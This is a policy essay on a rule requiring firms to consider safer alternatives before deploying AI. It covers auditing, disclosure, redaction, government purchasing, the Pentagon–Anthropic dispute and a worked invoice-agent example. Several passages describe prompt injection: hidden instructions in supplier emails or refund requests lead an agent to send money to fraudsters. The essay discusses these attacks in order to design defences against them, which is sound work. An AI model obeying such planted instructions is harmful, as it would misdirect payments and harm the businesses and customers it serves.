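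Public bodies can also have conflicts of interest. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that the chair of ARIA, a government research funder, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic while keeping his public post. Onwurah asked the minister whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. A safer-alternatives rule should state in advance that some conflicts disqualify a person from ruling on infeasibility claims altogether.

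Governments may also depend on the companies they oversee. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury. Ministers might hesitate to offend the laboratory's donors, even though the laboratory won't judge infeasibility claims.

### Choosing the reviewer

| Reviewer | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Comparing firms, checking accounts, making the decision | Too few, and often paid less than industry staff |
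| Accredited auditors | Rerunning tests of common products | Loyal to whoever chooses and pays them |
| Expert panel | Judging whether a safer method exists | Slow, with members who may have ties to developers |
| Rival developer | Showing that an alternative works | Gains from burdening a competitor |

Agency staff should make the final decision, since a ruling on infeasibility determines how much risk other people must bear. The Commons committee likewise argues that risk decisions generally must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. An auditor or panel can report that the safer tool costs £40,000 more, but shouldn't decide whether that is too much.

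Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for auditing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that AISI would need a wider mandate. Certification can show that an auditor is competent, which is useful in a new field, but it did not stop the Gujarat auditors from misreporting.

AISI's free testing software, Inspect, may be more useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. If firms had to submit their tests in a common format like Inspect's, an auditor could often rerun one in an afternoon instead of rebuilding it from a written description.

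An expert panel could decide each quarter which methods of removing hazardous knowledge have worked, and agency staff could apply its findings to many claims. This role draws on the EU's scientific panel, which can have up to 60 independent experts and can warn the AI Office about dangerous models. An expert panel would be too slow to judge claims about individual refund agents.

A developer that has filtered its own training data knows what the filtering cost and how much it reduced the model's performance, which no public body knows. The developer would probably be eager to tell a regulator that a competitor could do the same, but it might leave out the customers it lost as a result. The regulator should therefore ask for records of the filtering's costs and effects, and collect them from each developer separately so that competitors don't learn each other's costs.

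### A review procedure

A workable procedure would combine these reviewers and borrow most of its design from Gujarat:

1. The firm files its claim on a standard form, with raw test logs, the figures behind any cost estimate and the signature of a responsible officer.
2. Agency staff read every claim and compare it with similar deployments.
3. They select claims for a full check. These include every claim that involves physical or irreversible harm, any that look odd, and a random 20% of the rest.
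4. The regulator assigns an auditor at random from those without a conflict, and pays the auditor from a levy on the firms that file claims.
5. The auditor reruns the tests with some new cases, and puts as much effort into the alternative as the firm put into its own choice.
6. A second team repeats a fifth of the auditors' checks without warning. Auditors whose results hold up get more work.
7. The agency rules on the claim. If the claim fails, the firm must adopt the alternative, and if the firm knowingly made a false statement, it also pays a penalty.

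A firm that refuses the auditor access should automatically lose its infeasibility claim. The regulator then avoids AISI's problem, because it does not have to force anyone to hand over a model. The firm has a reason to cooperate, because it can keep the dangerous permission only if the regulator accepts the claim. The rule is hard on a deployer whose foreign supplier refuses access, but that deployer can look for another supplier or have a person approve each action.

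Random checks are most likely to catch firms that file many false claims. If checking a false claim always exposed it, a 20% sample would catch a firm with one false claim 20% of the time and a firm with five 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). As with any other breach, the penalty for a false statement has to be high enough to account for the chance that it goes undetected. But it should not apply to honest mistakes, or firms will put as little as possible in writing.

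The workload looks manageable for ordinary deployments. Suppose 2,000 claims arrive each year, reading one takes two hours, and a full check takes five working days. If a fifth of the claims get a full check and a second team repeats a fifth of those checks, the regulator and its auditors need about 13 full-time people. At £100,000 each, including overheads, they would cost £1.3 million a year, which is £650 per claim and about 2% of AISI's £66 million. The time per check is a guess, and doubling it would bring the total to about 24 people.

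Infeasibility claims about frontier models would cost far more to check than claims about other models, because auditors would need scarce specialists and a great deal of computing. It would make sense to review those claims individually, with the developer paying the full cost through the regulator.

### Claims that would escape review

The laboratory's claim about dangerous viruses would probably pass this procedure even if it were false. Testing it directly would require retraining the model without the virus data, which no regulator could afford. Auditors could ask for experiments on small models, but the laboratory could reply, perhaps correctly, that a model thousands of times larger behaves differently.

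Infeasibility claims that rest on predictions are also hard to judge. Nobody can show today that customers won't leave next year or that a new tool won't cause an unforeseen problem. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* notes that some risks appear only once a system is in use, which is true of both the original system and the safer alternative. The regulator could accept such a claim for 12 months and then compare the prediction with what happened, either at the firm or at others that switched. If a firm has overestimated its costs three years in a row, the regulator should be much more skeptical of its next estimate.

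Reviewers will also miss evidence that a firm deliberately avoids gathering. An engineer may strongly suspect that a safer method would work, but managers may refuse to pay for the experiment. The firm can then hand over the results of every test it has run without disclosing anything that contradicts its claim. The regulator would probably learn of this only if the engineer spoke up, and the Commons committee lists weak whistleblower protection among Britain's ten gaps.

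## What is published and what stays confidential

An engineer, a supplier whose product was rejected, or a competitor that uses the alternative every day can object to a firm's claim that an alternative is infeasible only after seeing the claim. Publishing the full alternatives analysis would let all of them read it, but it would also give fraudsters access.

The phone company's file on its refund agent would contain some parts that are harmless and some that are not:

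| Part of the file | Who could misuse it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and performance floor | Almost nobody | |
| Options considered and grounds for rejecting them | Almost nobody | |
| Weaknesses found in tests | Fraudsters | Copy the wording that tricked the agent |
| Security details | Fraudsters | Ask for £39 if the monitor checks refunds above £40 |
| Prices and suppliers' quotes | Competitors, other suppliers | Undercut the company or raise their own quotes |
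| Product plans | Competitors | Launch first |
| Test logs | Identity thieves | Collect customers' details from real emails |

The options and the grounds for rejecting them are what outsiders most need to see, and they are among the least dangerous parts.

### The case for publication

Publication lets outsiders name alternatives that the firm missed. A consumer group must know that the phone company has ruled out having clerks send refunds before it can point to a broadband company whose clerks do so. Publication also saves other firms work, because forty phone companies would otherwise each pay to test the same refund tool.

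False claims are also riskier when they are public. If the phone company reports that a supplier's narrow tool failed on a third of refunds, the supplier has a strong reason to check, and may recognize that the company left out a basic setting, which a regulator's staff would probably miss.

### The case against

Attackers are a bigger worry for AI than for chemical plants in that they don't need to reach a site to exploit a weakness. Someone who learns which hidden instruction fools a refund agent can try it from anywhere, on every company that runs the same agent. Even the list of options can help an attacker. If the company has rejected "a clerk sends each refund", a fraudster knows that no clerk is checking, though they could also learn this by requesting a refund and seeing how quickly it arrives.

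Trade secrets matter more to developers than to deployers. A laboratory that explains why it rejected one way of filtering its training data may reveal how it trains its models, while a deployer such as the phone company mostly has prices to keep secret.

The hardest objection to answer is that firms write less candidly when they expect outsiders to read their documents. A published entry saying "safer, but we rejected it on cost" would help an injured customer prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, so lawyers will want the entry removed or the option never discussed. American states had a similar fear about listing their dangerous roads, and Congress responded by barring the use of those lists as evidence in damages suits. Copying that protection would probably make AI analyses more candid, but it would also deprive the people the rule is meant to protect of evidence. A better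 answer is to penalise a firm whose public summary leaves out an option that appears in its full file, although firms could still avoid the penalty by never writing the option down.

### Contra Costa County

Refineries and chemical plants in Contra Costa County must write a report on each analysis within 30 days of finishing it. The report lists the safer systems the team considered, which of them it adopted, and the grounds for finding any of them infeasible. Contra Costa Health's guidance requires "meaningful detail" on those grounds and enough evidence to satisfy the county, and it doesn't accept reduced profits or higher costs as the only evidence.

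The plant keeps the report on site, where all its employees can read it, and shows it to the county at inspections or on request. If a plant is unsure whether the county will accept its reasons, it can ask, and the county replies with a written ruling that explains its calculations and lists the alternatives it considered. An AI regulator could publish similar rulings, with confidential details removed, so that other firms would know which reasons the regulator rejects.

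The county's elected supervisors receive a report on the programme each October. In its guidance for that report, the county asks plants to briefly describe every safer system they put in place over the past year, but it doesn't ask them to list the ones they declined. A resident can therefore learn that a plant replaced one solvent but not that it declined to replace five others.

### The federal chemical programme

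EPA has changed the public's right to ask chemical plants for information three times since 2017, and in February 2026 it proposed a fourth change. EPA (2026) sets out the history:

| Rule | Who can ask a plant for hazard information | EPA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone, with an answer due in 45 days | Residents and first responders can prepare |
| 2019 | Nobody | Facts gathered in one place help terrorists choose a target |
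| 2024 | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | 90% of worst-case toxic releases stay within that distance |
| 2026 proposal | Nobody, but EPA would publish set facts online | Saves plants $12.8 million a year |

The saving averages about $1,100 a year for each of the roughly 11,500 plants in the programme. The duty that would be removed has hardly been tried. Most of the 2017 rule never took effect, and Beveridge & Diamond list the 2024 information duties on the same May 2027 timetable as the alternatives analysis.

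The evidence on security is limited but leans towards openness. The 2019 rule relied on a Justice Department report from 2000, which found that criminals benefit when someone assembles scattered public facts. In 2024 EPA cited two studies that found no link between public information and deliberate attacks, and noted that the industries it covers had suffered no such attack since the 1970s. The 2026 proposal would, for security reasons, remove the map from EPA's website and limit searches to a county or a plant's name. But EPA also notes in the proposal that its Toxics Release Inventory already publishes plant and chemical data without added risk. This evidence doesn't prove that full openness would be safe, because attacks are rare and the most sensitive data were never freely available.

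The 2024 duty to disclose refusals is the part worth copying in an AI rule. Nearby residents could ask a plant which recommendations it had declined for closing gaps between the standards it was built to and current ones. The EPA's proposal would end this duty. According to *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (Mills and Brogdon, 2026), it would also end the duty to document such refusals, along with refusals of recommendations on natural hazards, power loss and the siting of equipment. Without that documentation, inspectors could not review the refusals.

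The same proposal would require new plants to report which kinds of safer design they rejected and whether the reason was, for example, cost or technical infeasibility. EPA wants these data because it has too little evidence to judge whether such analyses work. Set categories would suit AI too, because a regulator could count how often each firm cites cost and examine more closely those that cite it most.

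People who wanted more information than the website offered could ask their local emergency planning committee, but a 2023 survey found that about a third of those committees were inactive or of unknown status. The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) reports that the changes were still a proposal on 12 November, and describes alarm among residents and first responders in a Georgia county that had a chemical fire in 2024.

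### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If they materially change their published safety framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

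That last duty is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring developers to disclose a rejected option. A developer that promises to test every model with outside experts and then drops the promise must publicly explain why. But it has nothing to explain if it never made the promise, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, treats the level of detail in frameworks as something California still has to decide.

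Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, but only as far as the same concerns allow, so they can sometimes withhold the reason too. Redactions don't expire. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years but don't have to send it to the state.

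The summaries of risk from internal use, reports of critical safety incidents and whistleblower reports go only to officials and are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly figures on incidents and whistleblower reports, with names removed.

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A safer-alternatives rule should apply the same principle to published reasons for rejecting an option.

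### The EU code of practice

Developers that sign the EU code send far more to the regulator than to the public. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the AI Office must get a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer files an interim version. The developer can redact this report only where national security law requires it. The report includes:

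- a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, and the conditions that would undermine it
- all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- the safety measures and their known limitations
- an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

Requiring random samples is clever because it stops a developer from showing only its best examples. The outline of future work shows that developers will hand over product plans if the recipient keeps them secret, as the AI Act requires the AI Office to do.

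The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. It needn't publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The code requires developers to give reasons in one situation similar to rejecting an alternative, which is when they depart from the listed security measures. A developer that does so must explain to the AI Office how its substitute achieves the same objective. It must also keep a record of its key safety decisions in case the office asks for it. An AI rule could similarly require a firm that keeps a listed permission to explain why its configuration is as safe as one without it.

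The code also protects outside evaluators who want to publish their findings. A developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

The EU may be able to rely mainly on one confidential reader. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A rule that covered thousands of deployers would depend much more on outside readers.

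### What developers publish about rejected options

Developers already explain some of their choices. For example, in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it applies a wide safety margin to cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5, and it recommended that model over Fable 5.2 for most everyday work.

These disclosures are useful, and the last one even names an alternative. But in the first example, the option Anthropic rejected, a narrower margin, was less cautious than the one it chose. Developers have good commercial reasons to publicise decisions like that and few to announce that they rejected a safer design. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code makes them publish such rejections, so a safer-alternatives rule would have to.

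### Three levels of access

| Level | Who can see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Purpose, performance floor, every option considered, the ground for each rejection and the main figure behind it |
| Supervised access | Approved outside reviewers, affected workers and their representatives | Test methods, results and cost estimates, without passwords or customers' details |
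| Full file | The regulator and the auditor it assigns | Everything, unredacted, including raw test logs |

The public summary can be short. This is what the phone company's might look like, with invented figures:

| Option | Decision | Ground | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | Rejected | Misses the floor | Refunds take two months; the floor is three days |
| Script for duplicate charges | Adopted for those cases | | Covers 40% of refunds |
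| Small model sends refunds | Rejected | Less accurate | 300 wrong refunds per 10,000, against 100 |
| Agent drafts, clerk sends | Rejected | Takes too long | 333 hours of clerks' time a month |

Nothing in this table would help a thief much, but a competitor could use the last row to challenge the claim. It could work out that 333 hours is the work of only slightly more than two full-time clerks, and tell the regulator that it manages with two.

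Affected workers should see more than the public because they know the job. A clerk would notice if the company's cost estimate allowed eight minutes for a refund that takes two. The company could ask the clerk to sign a confidentiality agreement, as California's refinery rule allows when workers need to see trade secrets.

Supervised access can fail if it is too inconvenient. Members of the public can read the worst-case accident studies for American chemical plants, but generally only on paper in federal reading rooms. They can request studies for ten plants a year, plus any plant whose danger zone reaches their own area. EPA concedes that the rooms are few and generally far from the communities at risk. An AI regulator could let approved readers view files remotely on a system that logs what they open and blocks copying.

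### Reasons and expiry dates for redactions

Anyone who redacts information from the summary or the supervised file should state, for each redaction, what kind of information is missing, who could misuse it and when the redaction expires. For example, "this is the refund size above which our monitor checks a payment, and a fraudster could stay below it" gives a reason without revealing the number, but "security" alone is not enough.

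American chemical law offers a precedent for expiry. Since Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, most claims of confidentiality under it have lapsed after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Ten years is too long for AI, where few of these secrets will matter after two. These periods are judgements:

| Redacted information | When the redaction lapses |
|---|---|
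| A weakness the firm has fixed | 90 days after the fix |
| A weakness it hasn't fixed | When the firm retires the configuration, with a fresh justification every six months |
| Security settings | When the firm changes them or retires the configuration |
| Prices | End of the contract, or two years if sooner |
| Product plans | Launch, or 12 months if sooner |
| Personal details | Never |

The rule should contain these dates before anyone files. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets filed under a promise of confidentiality. The Court found no right to compensation for data filed after Congress changed the terms.

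A regulator couldn't check every redaction, but it could check a random sample and any that a reader challenged. It would always hold the unredacted text, so it could settle most challenges by reading a paragraph.

Redactions for unfixed weaknesses also matter when the regulator compares a system with its alternatives. Cryptographers have held since the 19th century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the phone company argues that people would rob its agent if they knew how it worked, the regulator should assess the agent as though they already know. A £50 limit enforced by the payment provider would hold even if everyone knew about it.

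## Government purchasing as a place to start

When a government is the customer, it can ask for safer alternatives without a new law. Suppose a pension agency wants AI to handle requests from pensioners who have changed banks. A fraudster who gets a false account number into the records will receive someone else's pension. One supplier offers an agent that changes the records itself, but could also sell a version that checks the documents and prepares the change for a clerk to approve.

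The purchasing agency defines the agent's purpose, so the supplier can't word it to exclude the safer version. The agency can make access for testing a condition of the contract, whereas the British and American AI testing institutes depend on developers' agreement. It can also refuse to buy the agent without having to prove that it is dangerous, although it generally has to choose between bidders on criteria it announced in advance. Once a supplier has built the safer version for one agency, others can buy it, and a regulator can point to it as an alternative that works.

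Government buyers don't automatically want the safer version, though. When a pension payment goes missing, the pensioner suffers, but the agency's managers are judged on the budget and the backlog. Officials therefore need a rule as much as firms do.

### What American rules say about alternatives

The White House budget office (OMB) issued two memos on AI in federal agencies on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers how they buy it. Both still appear to be in force. A 2026 commentary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) treats the first as current, and an OECD policy database entry, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026), described the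 second in May.

The memo on use requires an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The pension system would probably qualify. The agency must state the system's purpose and its expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", and document the potential impacts "of using or not using AI". It therefore has to consider keeping its current process and going without AI, but it doesn't have to consider using a smaller model or giving the system fewer permissions.

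Elsewhere, the memo says agencies' policies should aim to promote models that use less data, "require less compute" and are easier to explain, "where possible". This is the closest it comes to preferring a smaller model. But the aim applies to general policies, so nobody has to show that a particular purchase met it.

The Biden administration's version, which this memo replaced, went a little further. If agencies couldn't quantify the benefits, it told them to show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies.

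The memo's definitions also affect which alternatives look attractive to agencies. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so an agency can avoid the assessment by choosing an ordinary script. Using AI but having a clerk approve each change doesn't avoid it, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

The purchasing memo contains no duty to compare alternatives, and it tells agencies to seek "state-of-the-art AI capabilities", which pulls the other way. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, has since issued a standard clause for buying large language models. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's regulations, so it lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule.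 The clause gives the government several useful powers:

- It can run automated tests for safety and other qualities, and it can suspend use of the model "at any time".
- The supplier must tell it about a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails within seven days of identifying the change.
- Before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new ones side by side, for 30 days if the new version is a major one and 15 if it is minor. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that "reasonable efforts" falls short of a guarantee.
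- The clause overrides the supplier's own terms of service where they conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The clause does not appear to require bidders to offer a safer alternative, but it gives agencies most of what they would need to compare two configurations, including the right to test the system in the form their staff use.

### Canada and Britain

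Canada and Britain ask about alternatives more directly. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire in which departments report whether they considered a process without automation, why they preferred automation, and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system.

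Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records about the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. Central government departments must publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with people. The template has a field for the alternatives a department considered.

Both are light forms of the analyse-only duty. A department could write "manual processing was too slow" without giving a figure or running a test. Canada's question also covers only non-automated alternatives, so a department needn't mention a narrower version of the same system.

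The published records can also come too late to affect the choice. If a department publishes its reasons after signing the contract, a reader who spots a better option can only suggest it for next time.

### Where a safer-alternatives step fits

FAS has found that agencies and suppliers struggle to work out at which stage of a purchase to assess risks. A safer-alternatives rule should therefore name the stages. OMB's purchasing memo already contains provisions for each stage that the rule could build on.

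| Stage | What the memo asks for | What the rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Thorough research, with demonstrations in realistic conditions | Ask suppliers which permissions the task needs, and look at options without AI |
| Specification | Requirements based on outcomes | Set a performance floor, and leave the word "agent" out of the purpose |
| Bid scoring | Tests of the systems on offer, as far as practicable | Test each bidder's main and safer options on the same cases |
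| Award | Rights to test and monitor the system | Record why the agency rejected a safer option, and keep the right to switch to it |
| Renewal | Periodic reviews of the system's value, including its risk | Compare it with products that have come on sale since |

The specification matters most, because it determines what the agency can reward when it scores bids. Renewal is the easiest stage to neglect. The memo applies to extensions of older contracts as well as new ones, so a step at renewal would eventually reach systems that agencies bought before anyone asked about alternatives.

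OMB also tells agencies to run their independent tests on data that the supplier can't see. This would stop a supplier from tuning its preferred option, but not the safer one, to the test cases.

### A draft clause

An agency could put this clause in its invitation to bidders:

1. Besides its main offer, each bidder must offer and price at least one safer option that meets the performance floor. The safer option must withhold a permission listed in Annex A, or use a smaller or more specialised model.
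2. The bidder must price both options for the same volume of work and state how much of the agency's staff time each would take.
3. The bidder must let the agency test both options for 30 days before the award, on cases that the agency chooses.
4. A smaller or more specialised model counts as a safer option only if the agency's tests support this.
5. A bidder that can't offer a safer option must explain why, with evidence. The agency may reject a bid whose explanation is inadequate.
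6. During the contract, the agency may switch to the safer option at the quoted price by giving 30 days' notice.

Paragraph 4 is necessary because a smaller model isn't always safer. Paragraph 6 prevents the supplier from raising the price of the safer version if the agency chooses the main offer and later has an incident.

A bidder might make its safer option clumsy or expensive so that its main offer looks better. Competition limits this in a way that regulation can't, because a bidder that submits a deliberately poor safer option risks losing the contract to a rival with a better one. This protection doesn't exist when there is only one bidder.

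The clause changes little if bids earn few points for safety. Suppose the pension agent costs $600,000 a year and the version with clerk approval costs $570,000. The agency handles 5,000 changes a month, and a clerk needs three minutes to review each one. That adds 3,000 hours a year, or $90,000 at $30 an hour, so the safer option costs $660,000 in total.

If the agency awards up to 30 points for price, in proportion to the cheapest option, the agent gets 30 and the safer option gets 27.3. If safety is worth 10 points, and the agent scores 4 and the safer option 8, the safer option wins by 1.3 points, all else being equal. If safety is worth only 5 points and those scores halve to 2 and 4, the safer option loses by 0.7. The agency should apply any vetoes for severe harms before it counts points.

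### Waivers, urgent purchases and weak buyers

An agency's chief AI officer can waive OMB's safeguards for a particular system if following them would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still justified. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows. These are good controls that a safer-alternatives rule could reuse. The exemption for pilots of "limited scale and duration" is a bigger weakness. The memo sets no maximum for either, so an agency could keep calling a system a pilot long after people have come to depend on it.

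Urgency is sometimes a good reason to postpone a long comparison. After a flood, an agency may need a system to process relief claims within days. It could buy one immediately, initially give it only the permissions it needs, and complete the analysis within, say, 90 days. An agency that has put off replacing an old system for three years shouldn't qualify for this exception.

These rules don't cover some purchases. Both memos exclude national security systems, and the purchasing memo also excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. GSA's clause generally doesn't cover AI that contractors use only internally, so a company that processes pension forms for the agency could use a far riskier agent than the agency would buy for itself.

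Many purchasing officers have never tested an AI system. The purchasing memo calls for a team with a mix of expertise. It also lets suppliers run the tests if the agency monitors them closely and gets results detailed enough to check, where practicable. An agency without technical staff will be tempted to rely on that option for every purchase, which would leave suppliers to judge their own alternatives. It would be better for a central body to test common products once and share the results. The memo already directs GSA to build an online collection of AI purchasing tools for federal agencies, which could also hold the test results.

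Large governments also depend on their suppliers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's summer draft. GSA changed several terms before issuing the final version. An agency that buys through a contractor has even less control. Zava notes that when a developer decides to retire a model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November 2026. An agency that had spent months comparing configurations built on that model would have had two months to repeat the work.

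### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government buyer with enough leverage to demand that an AI system have fewer permissions can also demand that it have more. In 2026, for example, the US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic lift its limits on military use of its Claude models, and the dispute went to court.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as the appeals court described them. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's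 systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that might disable its tools. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted this argument on 25 September, ruling 2–1 in the Pentagon's favour. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

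Anthropic says it refused because the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

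Anthropic had won a separate case in California in August, over a parallel designation under a different rule. Judge Rita Lin ruled that designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, interprets this to mean that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use powers outside the contract to punish the supplier for holding to them.

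By 20 November, the full appeals court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

The Pentagon has found that leaving a supplier takes time. On 11 September, six months after the removal order, it was still moving classified work off Claude and expected to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

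The disputed wording nearly spread to civilian agencies. GSA published its first draft clause soon after the break with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes. That draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped the licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

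Elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful missions the armed forces carry out, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work. But "any lawful use" is the broadest purpose a buyer can write, and it rules out every alternative that withholds a lawful use. A safer-alternatives rule could respect the government's authority and still require it to name the tasks that a supplier's limit would block, in a classified file if necessary, and explain why a narrower permission would not be enough. The rule should also ensure that a supplier that refuses a term loses only the contract. Otherwise, suppliers may stop offering limited versions to a government that could treat the limits as a threat.

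## The requirement applied to an invoice-paying agent

Suppose a company pays 200,000 supplier invoices a year and wants an AI agent to take over the work. A wrong payment, such as one to a fraudster's account, costs $5,000 on average. The case and all its figures are illustrative.

Similar products are already being tested. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents complete business payments without human authentication. The pilot is more cautious than the company's plan. According to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026), the buyer approves each invoice first, and the agent doesn't decide which ones to pay.

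The company has four options:

- **A:** A frontier agent reads suppliers' emails, decides what to pay and sends the money.
- **B:** The same agent drafts each payment, and a clerk approves it.
- **C:** A small model only reads invoices and copies out details such as the amount. Ordinary software pays if the supplier and bank account are on file, the amount matches a purchase order and the invoice is still unpaid. Everything else goes to a clerk.
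- **D:** Staff do all the work, as they do now.

Option A can send money without a person's approval, so the company needs an alternatives analysis before launch. Option C needs one too, because the permissions trigger covers ordinary software that acts on a model's output.

The company states its purpose as paying suppliers the right amount by the due date. It sets its performance floor at 98% of invoices paid on time, the rate its staff achieve now. All four options meet this floor. The floor leaves out accuracy because the comparison counts wrong payments as harm. If the company had set a floor at its staff's current accuracy, option A would have failed immediately, because it makes twice as many wrong payments as they do.

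### What could go wrong

The trade publication PYMNTS argues in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that the biggest risk from a finance agent is its authority. Companies normally make sure that no one person can add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money, but an agent with access to the systems for all three steps can do so alone.

The agent also reads emails from strangers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He recommends that when a model reads something from an outsider, it should have no more power than that outsider. Under this rule, the agent should not have access to the company's bank account while it reads a stranger's invoice, because the stranger would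 not have that access.

Option C follows this rule. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests, for example, having software check that a model reading an outside document returns only a number. A hidden instruction could still make the model return $9,000 instead of $900, but the amount wouldn't match the purchase order.

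Some evidence suggests that a small model could do this job. On an invoice-matching test in *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini succeeded 99.3% of the time and the larger GPT-4o 98.8%, but the even smaller GPT-4.1 nano succeeded only 85.7% of the time. If all of GPT-4o mini's failures were misread invoices, the payment rules would have to stop about 96% of them to reach C's assumed error rate of 0.03%.

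### Costs and losses

| Option | Wrong payments a year | Expected loss | Running cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent pays | 200 (0.10%) | $1.0m | $0.4m | $1.4m |
| B: agent drafts, clerk approves | 40 (0.02%) | $0.2m | $1.0m | $1.2m |
| C: small model and fixed rules | 60 (0.03%) | $0.3m | $0.6m | $0.9m |
| D: staff | 100 (0.05%) | $0.5m | $2.0m | $2.5m |

Each ratio below is a safer option's extra cost divided by the loss it avoids, as in a draft checklist from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). With *k* set to 3 in the gross disproportion test, the company may refuse a safer option only if its ratio is above 3.

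| Switch | Extra cost | Loss avoided | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | $0.2m | $0.7m | 0.3 | Must switch |
| A to B | $0.6m | $0.8m | 0.75 | Must switch if C isn't available |
| C to B | $0.4m | $0.1m | 4 | May refuse |
| A to D | $1.6m | $0.5m | 3.2 | May refuse |

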